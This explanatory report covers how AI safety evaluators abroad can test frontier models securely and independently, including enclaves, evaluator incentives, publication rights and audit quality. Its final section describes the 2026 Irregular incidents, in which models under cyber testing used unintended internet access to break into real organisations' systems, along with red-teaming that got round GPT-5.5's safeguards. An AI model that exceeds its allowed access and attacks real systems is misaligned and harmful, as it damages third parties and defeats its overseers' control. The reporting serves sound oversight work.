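Enclaves are particularly useful for keeping data from foreign courts. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that American cloud companies control, even if the servers are abroad. The company may be able to hand over an evaluator's questions in readable form if they are kept in an ordinary cloud account, but not if they exist only inside a properly working enclave.

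Evaluators can also withhold questions until they need them and use each one only once. The American government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with the company Scale on a chemistry test whose 600 questions they keep private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tried the test on roughly 30 models. If Scale reached any of those models through a developer's servers, the developer could have recorded the questions. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that a developer had kept this promise.

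Rationing test questions makes scores less precise. If an evaluator divides 1,000 questions among five models, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if every model answers all 1,000. Secrecy also stops outsiders from spotting bad questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators as a partial solution, but a foreign government would still have to accept a score on a test it had never read.

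Staged disclosure means telling the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else. An evaluator might report a weakness to the developer within hours, brief selected governments next, and publish a summary after the fix. This gives attackers less time to use the weakness, but other researchers cannot check the finding in the meantime, and the developer may delay the fix or remove too much from the summary.

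An evaluator's government may want to learn of dangerous findings before the developer does. Britain and the United States both have procedures for deciding whether to report a newly found software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. A developer could reasonably worry that a foreign state institute would tell its government about a flaw the developer's model had found, and tell no one else. The developer and evaluator should agree in advance who is told what and when, although their contract may not override the security laws of the evaluator's country.

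Vetting and security clearances reduce the risk from insiders, but they cause delays and leave fewer testers to choose from. They help less with carelessness. Tlaie and Farrell list threats ranging from a login key posted online by mistake to a state-backed hacking campaign, and a clearance prevents neither. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. When the work crosses a border, a clearance can count against a tester because it shows that her own government trusts her, and the developer may fear that government's intelligence service.

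Confidentiality agreements can back up all these measures, but damages for a breach cannot undo the leak of a model. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. That protection is harder to rely on when the work crosses borders. For example, a tester in London who wants to report a Californian developer to a British official may not know which country's law would protect her.

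### A biological test with two secrets

Suppose government scientists in country A have written 200 secret questions to measure how much a model would help with dangerous biological work. A company in country B has an unreleased model and will not send its weights abroad. Britain and the United States are an obvious example. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain has no major AI developer, yet AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. If A's scientists send their questions through the company's normal interface, the company can read them. An enclave offers a way to keep the questions secret from the company and the weights secret from the scientists.

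AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran a trial evaluation inside a secure enclave in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once the enclave held the model and the questions. But the trial used public stand-ins for both, the old model GPT-2 and a set of ordinary biology questions, and Anthropic could read AISI's test code.

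In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it on hazards including biological weapons, using private questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore, so the method has already worked between a government and a foreign developer.

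Adapted to A and B, the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe would run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the test, on who may see the results and on who will host the enclave. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
2. The host starts the enclave. Its chip contains secret numbers that the manufacturer put there, and uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software that is running.
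3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software it expected. It includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. If necessary, the company supplies a mock version of its model, and A's scientists write their test code against it.
5. Each side uploads its code and secrets over an encrypted connection. Either can black out parts of its code, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
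6. Both sides approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The hardest part of the first step is deciding who sees the model's answers, which may be more dangerous than the questions. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Similarly, A's scientists could receive all 200 answers while the company received only the total score. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, which is far too little to reveal a question but also too little to help the company repair the model. A could first tell the company which broad type of safeguard had failed, then let a vetted employee read a few answers at a secure site in A.

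A also cannot tell which model it has tested, because the weights are hidden. The company could load a safer version than the one it plans to sell. To guard against this, the enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, and a regulator in B could later compare it with the released model's fingerprint.

The enclave's secrecy depends on the chip manufacturer and the cloud company not working together against its users. In the 2026 trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI knew and accepted that some of Google's code was not open to inspection. This arrangement may be good enough for questions about harmful content in Singapore. For classified biology, A would have to assume that B's intelligence services could not compel the companies to cooperate. If B is the United States, choosing another cloud company would not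 solve this, because the main makers of suitable chips are American too.

Hosting the enclave in A would move the risk to the company. Its weights would cross the border in encrypted form, which could raise export questions, and A's intelligence service could get physical access to the machine. Tlaie and Farrell say only the most capable states could manage attacks that infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. A third country could host the enclave, but both sides would then have to trust that country.

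Model size is another limit, because the 2026 trial used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 of them, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to such clusters. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Enclaves are also much better suited to a fixed list of questions than to red-teaming, because a red-teamer has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

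A should therefore probably split its questions. It could run the private but unclassified ones in an enclave in B and accept the remaining risk. For the classified ones, it could use what Bucknall and colleagues call a trusted intermediary. If the two governments already share secrets of this kind, B's own testing institute could put A's questions to the model at a government site, without the company seeing the questions or A holding the model. A would have to trust B's government with the questions and the result. If it doesn't, the classified part of the test probably won't happen.

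## Who pays the evaluator and what else it depends on

An evaluator with reasons to soften its findings can write a misleading report even if the test protects everyone's secrets. The most familiar reason is that the company being evaluated chose the evaluator, pays it and can hire another next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report may wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

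### When honesty pays

A simple inequality shows what such a decision depends on. Suppose an evaluator has found something bad. Let r be the added chance that an adverse report loses the client, V the value of that client's future business, p the chance that someone finds out about a false report, and L the loss the evaluator would then suffer. On average honesty costs r × V and lying costs p × L, so honest reporting pays when

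r × V < p × L.

Nobody has measured these terms for AI, so the figures here are illustrative. If r is 30%, V is $2 million, p is 10% and L is $6 million, both sides equal $600,000 and a purely selfish evaluator would be indifferent. The table shows how a border could change each term with the other three held fixed.

| Term | A border could favour lying | A border could favour honesty |
|---|---|---|
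| r, 30% | 40%, because dropping a foreign firm annoys no local official. Honesty costs $800,000. | 15%, because a foreign regulator trusts this evaluator and few others. Honesty costs $300,000. |
| V, $2 million | $3 million, because the evaluator has no customers at home to replace this one. Honesty costs $900,000. | $1 million, because its home government gives it other work. Honesty costs $300,000. |
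| p, 10% | 5%, because the developer's regulator cannot inspect files abroad. Lying costs $300,000. | 20%, because a second government repeats the tests. Lying costs $1.2 million. |
| L, $6 million | $3 million, because victims would have to sue in another country. Lying costs $300,000. | $9 million, because exposure would end its work in two countries. Lying costs $900,000. |

If all four terms moved in favor of lying, honesty would cost the evaluator $1.2 million and lying only $150,000. If all four moved in favor of honesty, honesty would cost $150,000 and lying $1.8 million. One can therefore infer very little from an evaluator being foreign without also knowing who its other customers are and who can check its work.

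The inequality leaves out conscience, which many evaluators have. It also assumes a false report is a deliberate lie, but in AI testing the more likely problem is a superficial test or a serious caveat left to an appendix. These are hard to detect, so p is probably low. V need not be money; for a non-profit that takes no fees, it is access to the next unreleased model.

### The Gujarat experiment

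The best evidence that different incentives produce different reports comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme already had safeguards, including a limit on how many consecutive years an auditor could return to the same factory.

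For two years, the researchers and the regulator ran a different system for 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. It had four new features:

- The organisers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of sites soon after the audit and took the same measurements again.
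- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

The other 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings also clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by poor equipment. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant factory as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not simply reflect more honest people taking the new jobs.

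The factories responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, or about 28%, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The reduction depended on a regulator that could punish serious violations. Truthful reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

In the inequality, random assignment brings r close to zero because a factory can't drop an auditor it didn't choose. Central payment removes the factory's control over V, re-checks raise p, and accuracy pay raises L. But the organisers changed all of these together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and a government that copied only the central fund might get much less benefit. Gujarat adopted random assignment in its audit rules in 2015.

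The comparison with AI works well for incentives but poorly for measurement. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but anyone re-checking an AI evaluation needs the same version of the model, the developer's permission, and some agreement on what makes a good test.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. Suppose that only eight evaluators in the world can competently test a model for cyberattacks, and five of them are foreign to the developer. If the developer's government bars foreign evaluators from testing the most dangerous models, three remain. If one of those has a conflict of interest, the evaluator must be drawn at random from the other two. Both would expect to be assigned the same developer again next year, so r would rise again.

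Central payment would be easier to copy. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would stop a single developer from cutting off a critic's income. But if the Forum, which belongs to the developers, also controlled the money, evaluators would still depend on them as a group. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, told CNBC that without official oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients happy. Fathom helped draft a bill in Congress along these lines, so he is not neutral, but Gujarat's old system is a good example of what he fears.

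### Refusing the fee

Evaluators have tried to set some limits themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter, since signed by more than 200 researchers, that went further and asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Neither document binds developers, so both work only if evaluators turn down jobs that don't meet the conditions, which is much easier for an organisation with financial reserves.

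METR has been able to operate without accepting funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations and research. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, while CNBC puts contributions to METR for all of 2024 at $13.6 million.

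METR refuses fees, so it needs a lot of money from donors to employ people who understand how developers train their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, points out that these people might otherwise work at the developers, so METR competes with the developers on pay. Few evaluators outside the United States could raise that much from donors.

Donors might also bias an evaluator. People who give to METR tend to worry about AI and could prefer alarming findings. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models before disagreeing with part of the company's next major report in May 2026.

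That adverse review doesn't seem to have ended METR's relationship with Anthropic either. Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access five months later, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. So r was apparently low in this case, but it is only one case, and Anthropic was under heavy public pressure to show that it welcomed criticism. If a developer quietly stopped working with a critic, there would be much less evidence of it.

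METR took no money for its investigation, with Redwood Research, of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but this did not free it from every pressure. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the two organisations edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they stood by the findings. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which belongs on the r × V side of the inequality, with access in place of money.

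OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but it cannot reassure an evaluator that fears an unfavorable one would lose it next year's contract.

### The right to publish

An evaluator that cannot publish its findings has little leverage over a developer, so publication terms may matter as much as fees. Publication terms improved considerably between late 2025 and late 2026, at least for the best-known evaluators.

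| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 | OpenAI, in writing | Confidential information, including the outputs of unreleased models |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, October 2026 (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anything, in effect, since it must approve the report |
| Anthropic's highest tier, October 2026 (METR) | METR | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
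| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

The older OpenAI terms gave the company the most control before a model's release, which is the worst time for it to have that control. One excerpt let researchers use results from a model's public version without approval, but an evaluator that found a danger before release needed OpenAI's written consent to tell anyone.

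The newer terms followed a dispute over editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026, although their chief executives had promised in September that evaluators would be free of it. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

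Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later. Anthropic staff may talk to the six METR evaluators much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about the excluded subjects. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it cannot veto publication. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This rule is clever because a developer that redacts too much risks an embarrassing public complaint, and a foreign government that reads only the public version learns which redactions to question.

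The lower tiers are much weaker. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether to expand its role. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. Accenture's Faculty is new to Anthropic and is paid by it, so it could depend on Anthropic both for money and for approval of its reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report", but the companies had not settled Faculty's reporting terms when they announced the deal.

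### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Only Apollo was founded outside the United States. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and will set its own priorities within that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's job is to find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

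Apollo's terms let OpenAI limit both what Apollo sees and what it publishes. According to UA.News, OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the public reports, but again not simply because a finding is unwelcome. The terms Apollo published, which Mowshowitz quotes, let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These protections are real, but they depend on OpenAI applying "confidential" in good faith.

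Critics thought the programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

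Goodfire has the most complicated interests of the four. It sells tools for examining what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers apparently thought they could earn more by staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

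Goodfire may well do excellent technical work for OpenAI, but if V includes a possible $5 billion sale, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a deal is worth $50 million, far more than any plausible fee. It would be clearer to call this work consultancy and keep the word "independent" for the others.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The violations included work that involved an outside evaluator.

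Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers said in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

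OpenAI rejected this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because neither side has published the messages in question.

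The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because cautious employees will say less whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, an employee at the centre of an outside investigation misjudged what he could share, so the rules were either unclear or easy to break. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator. Balesni said that former colleagues were already afraid to engage with outside groups.

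This caution would probably hinder a foreign evaluator more than a local one. An engineer in San Francisco who speaks to a tester in London has to consider company secrecy and whether the conversation counts as an export. A tester who works remotely has fewer chances to win people's trust in person and depends more on the contacts the company selects. Reuters reports that METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. A written list of subjects that employees may discuss without fear of dismissal would also help, and would cost a developer almost nothing.

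### Whether foreigners are freer

One argument for hiring evaluators from abroad is that distance protects them from local pressure. Developers and evaluators around San Francisco recruit from the same small group of people, so a tester who might want a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

Basing an evaluator in London separates it from the large developers less than it seems to. They have offices there too, and staff move between employers and across the Atlantic. A well-known 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning lists Korbak at AISI and Balesni at Apollo. Both later joined OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and OpenAI gained people who understood outside testing, but evaluators can evidently be offered jobs by developers based in other countries.

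Being in another country does more to protect an evaluator from the politics of the developer's home country. An American administration that wants fewer restrictions on its companies cannot cut AISI's budget or dismiss its director, but it can pressure developers to withhold models, as it reportedly did in September 2026.

The thin public record suggests that an evaluator's funding matters more than its nationality. METR, an American non-profit, reached an adverse finding about Anthropic. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI, a foreign state body, found a way round all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming. Neither evaluator takes the developer's money. Adverse public reports from evaluators that depend on developers' fees are harder to find, perhaps because these evaluators find fewer problems or because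 their contracts forbid publication.

The opposite argument is that a foreign evaluator is more exposed, because it relies on a few clients and two governments. Small specialists generally rely on a few clients, wherever they are based. Irregular has the same four American developers among its customers, and a firm with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves.

In financial auditing, the international ethics code for accountants treats it as a problem when one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees, and the firm normally has to resign if that lasts five years. An AI evaluator could hardly comply, because even if it earned the same amount from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, each would provide about 17% of its income.

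Developers could make the concentration worse. The Indian Express reported that one measure under discussion in October would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied only to individuals, an evaluator with enough staff could use a separate team for each company, as METR has apparently done with Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, each embedded evaluator would have only one client. A firm in Tel Aviv or London, with no other large developer nearby, would then find it very hard to publish anything that would end its contract.

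The point about two governments is also right, but it doesn't apply only to foreign evaluators. Apollo Research has designed tests for deception under contract to AISI and has also red-teamed for OpenAI, so it has had reason to keep both a British ministry and an American company satisfied. But METR, in California, lists AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Having several payers can even protect an evaluator, since no single one can close it down.

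A reader abroad needs to know how much of an evaluator's income comes from each client. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists its paying clients, including xAI, Anthropic, METR and Britain's science ministry. If evaluators also published each client's share, a foreign government could judge V for itself instead of guessing from where the evaluator is based.

### Governments that test companies they want to attract

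AISI does not charge developers, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose job includes attracting AI investment to Britain. In February 2025 the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. In July 2025 the department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British data centres and closer sharing of information with AISI.

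The same inequality applies here, but the sums are much larger. Suppose a minister hopes for a £2 billion investment and thinks that a harsh report would make it 1% less likely. The expected cost of honesty is £20 million, several times what a commercial evaluator would lose if a good client left. AISI's scientists would not lose that money themselves and may not care about it, but their minister would care.

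AISI has nevertheless published results that were awkward for a partner, including the GPT-5.5 finding in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but it released the model even though AISI had not been able to run proper tests on the final version. AISI has no legal power to insist on such tests. A ministry with that power might have used it, or might have hesitated in order to protect the investment.

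The American government has an interest in how both American and foreign models fare in evaluations. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave its testing centre a new mission that included guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. A few months later the centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that found its models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may be correct, and anyone can check much of it because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Still, because the centre promotes American models as well as testing foreign ones, it should expect foreign readers to check its findings.

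Singapore's IMDA has a milder conflict of interest. It both promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, and its first red-teaming challenge included a model from AI Singapore, whose models it helps to fund. The models in the challenge had codenames, which made it harder for testers to favour the local one.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner. American banks once had some choice, because they could change regulator by changing their legal form. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to an agency that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

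AI developers can already make a similar choice between countries. When testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes one government's institute can give its next model to another government's institute first, and each institute knows this. The choice would matter less if several institutes agreed on minimum terms for access and publication and kept to them.

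## Quality control and responsibility when testing is done abroad

An evaluator with no reason to soften its findings can still get them wrong. A buyer abroad often sees only a report, whereas a buyer in the same city can visit the laboratory and question the people who ran the test. The buyer abroad needs a way to tell whether another team would have reached the same result, and needs to know who pays if the test itself does damage, as tests did to several companies in 2026.

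### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have studied the problem by jointly testing the same models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it kept to the facts in a supplied text. They found that small differences in method and model settings could change the scores.

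A Singapore-led exercise, reported in June 2025, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A language model and human annotators both graded the answers, and the model's reliability as a grader varied. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the grading prompts and clearer guidelines for annotators, which suggests where the disagreements came from. For example, if a model refuses to explain a crime but gives some general background, one annotator may count a safe refusal and another a partial failure.

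In July 2025 the network moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led this exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants used both open and closed models, but they cared more about testing methods than about the models' scores. The exercise is therefore much more useful for understanding why national teams disagree than for measuring the size of their disagreements.

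Some of the disagreement may be impossible to remove. Singapore and South Korea ran a follow-up test on whether agents leak data during routine office work, with no attacker involved. Singapore AISI (2026) notes that automated and human graders may reach inconsistent results because they judge a task and its context differently. Whether an agent should put a colleague's mobile number in an email to a client depends partly on local custom. If a Korean and a Singaporean grader disagree about that, better software won't resolve it, and the report should probably give both answers.

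### How laboratories check one another

Chemistry laboratories have a routine for finding out whether they agree, called proficiency testing. An organiser divides one large batch of, say, contaminated water into identical bottles, checks that the bottles really are alike, and sends them to laboratories without telling them the answer. Each laboratory measures its bottle and reports back. The organiser then calculates a score for each one:

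z = (x − X) / σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value (often the median of all the results), and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. Beyond −3 or 3, the laboratory has to investigate.

Suppose six institutes run the same model on the same task and report success rates of 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% and 63%. The median is 50.5%. If σ is four percentage points, the institute that reported 63% has a z-score of about 3.1 and would have to look for its mistake.

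In AI testing, however, that institute may be the best of the six. A water sample contains a fixed amount of lead, but a model's measured ability depends on how well the tester draws it out. The institute that got 63% may have given the model better tools. If the ability is dangerous, a government most needs to see that institute's result, and a scoring rule based on the median would push the institute to do worse. Organisers could avoid this by running two rounds. In one, every team would follow an identical procedure, so differences would point to mistakes. In the other, each team would do its best, and the highest result that others could reproduce would become the reference.

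More runs are only a partial remedy for disagreement. The variance of one laboratory's result is roughly

s² = a² + b²,

where a is the random variation between runs and b is the variation between laboratories' set-ups. With 400 runs and a success rate near 50%, a is 2.5 percentage points. If b is 4 points (an assumption), s is about 4.7 points, and two competent laboratories could easily report results 10 points apart. Quadrupling the number of runs halves a but only reduces s to about 4.2. Money would be better spent on making the set-ups alike.

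AI has one clear advantage over chemistry here, because a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original and anyone can confirm this with a digital fingerprint. This advantage holds only when each laboratory has the weights. If the laboratories all query a private model over the internet, the developer may update it between their tests.

An organiser can also supply a model with a known fault. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had only ordinary access to the model, did not. Exercises like this test the evaluator as well as the model, which helps buyers who cannot otherwise judge the service they receive. A government could require a foreign evaluator to pass such an exercise, in addition to any accreditation, before relying on its reports.

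### Which auditors find more problems

Proficiency tests are useful for measurements but less informative about inspections, in which people visit a site and decide what to look at. The best evidence on inspections comes from factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out at nearly 6,000 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked the factories against buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and safety.

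Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

- A member of the team had audited the same factory before.
- The team had less experience or less training.
- All the auditors were men.
- The factory paid for the audit, not the company buying its goods.

The researchers adjusted for differences such as country and industry, but they could not send two teams to the same factory on the same day. They also counted reported violations rather than actual ones, so a team with a longer list may have been stricter rather than more accurate. The result on payment is the best supported, because the Gujarat experiment, which used random assignment, supports it.

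The finding on repeat visits is the most useful for AI. An evaluation organisation may need months to understand how a developer trains its models, so replacing it every year would waste much of that knowledge. But the study found the effect in individual auditors, so the organisation could keep the same client and change some of the staff assigned to it. Training should matter at least as much in AI as it does in factories. The result on all-male teams is harder to apply to AI. If it arose because some factory workers speak more freely to women, it might carry over to interviews with a developer's staff, but it would have little bearing on a team that reads logs in another country.

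Counting violations would be a poor way to rank AI auditors, though, because AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the factory buyers' codes.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular's tests in 2026 are the best-documented failure of quality control in this trade. The company had about 35 employees, according to a database figure that Globes reported in August. It ran simulated networks in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google searched for hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told they had no internet access. Internet access was in fact available, and some models used it to break into the systems of real organisations.

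During cybersecurity evaluations at Anthropic, models entered real organisations' systems, and nobody noticed for months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in a separate incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered an organisation's systems, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything.

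Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the original review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| Party | When it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July for three incidents, 9 September for the fourth |
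| Irregular | 27 July, from Anthropic | In an undated statement |
| Organisations that Claude models entered | From 27 July, from Anthropic | Still unnamed |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, after a press report |

The late-July dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular, as reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google's breaches happened in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them after a Wall Street Journal story and said it had notified the authorities. Irregular said it had timed its statement to follow comments from all relevant customers, but it appears to have published before Google commented.

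### One fault or several

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the developers' disclosures to a single issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web address, and their background check missed the match. Because the test environment had internet access, a few models targeted the real company.

OpenAI (2026) fits this, since it also describes a fictional target that shared its name with a real site. Google's account probably fits too. Anthropic's does not, because it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the matching name appears in only one of them. Most likely, one mistake in the network settings affected several scenarios, and the shared name accounts for only part of the damage. Irregular comes close to accepting this when it says that most of the issues it found involved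 internet access controls. The difference matters for the repair, because deleting one bad scenario would not protect clients from a fault in the underlying network.

The parties also describe the mistake differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also called it a misconfiguration, but it wrote of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular too, which can be both companies' fault. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so its engineers and a client could reasonably have had different ideas of what the set-up should be. Anthropic accepted that neither side had checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs closely enough.

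### How much the models' conduct mattered

Irregular considered the models' behaviour unremarkable. It said the real company had weak security and most leading models could have got in. According to Globes, experts interviewed by CNBC also thought the coverage was too dramatic, because the models had looked for vulnerabilities as their developers had set them to do.

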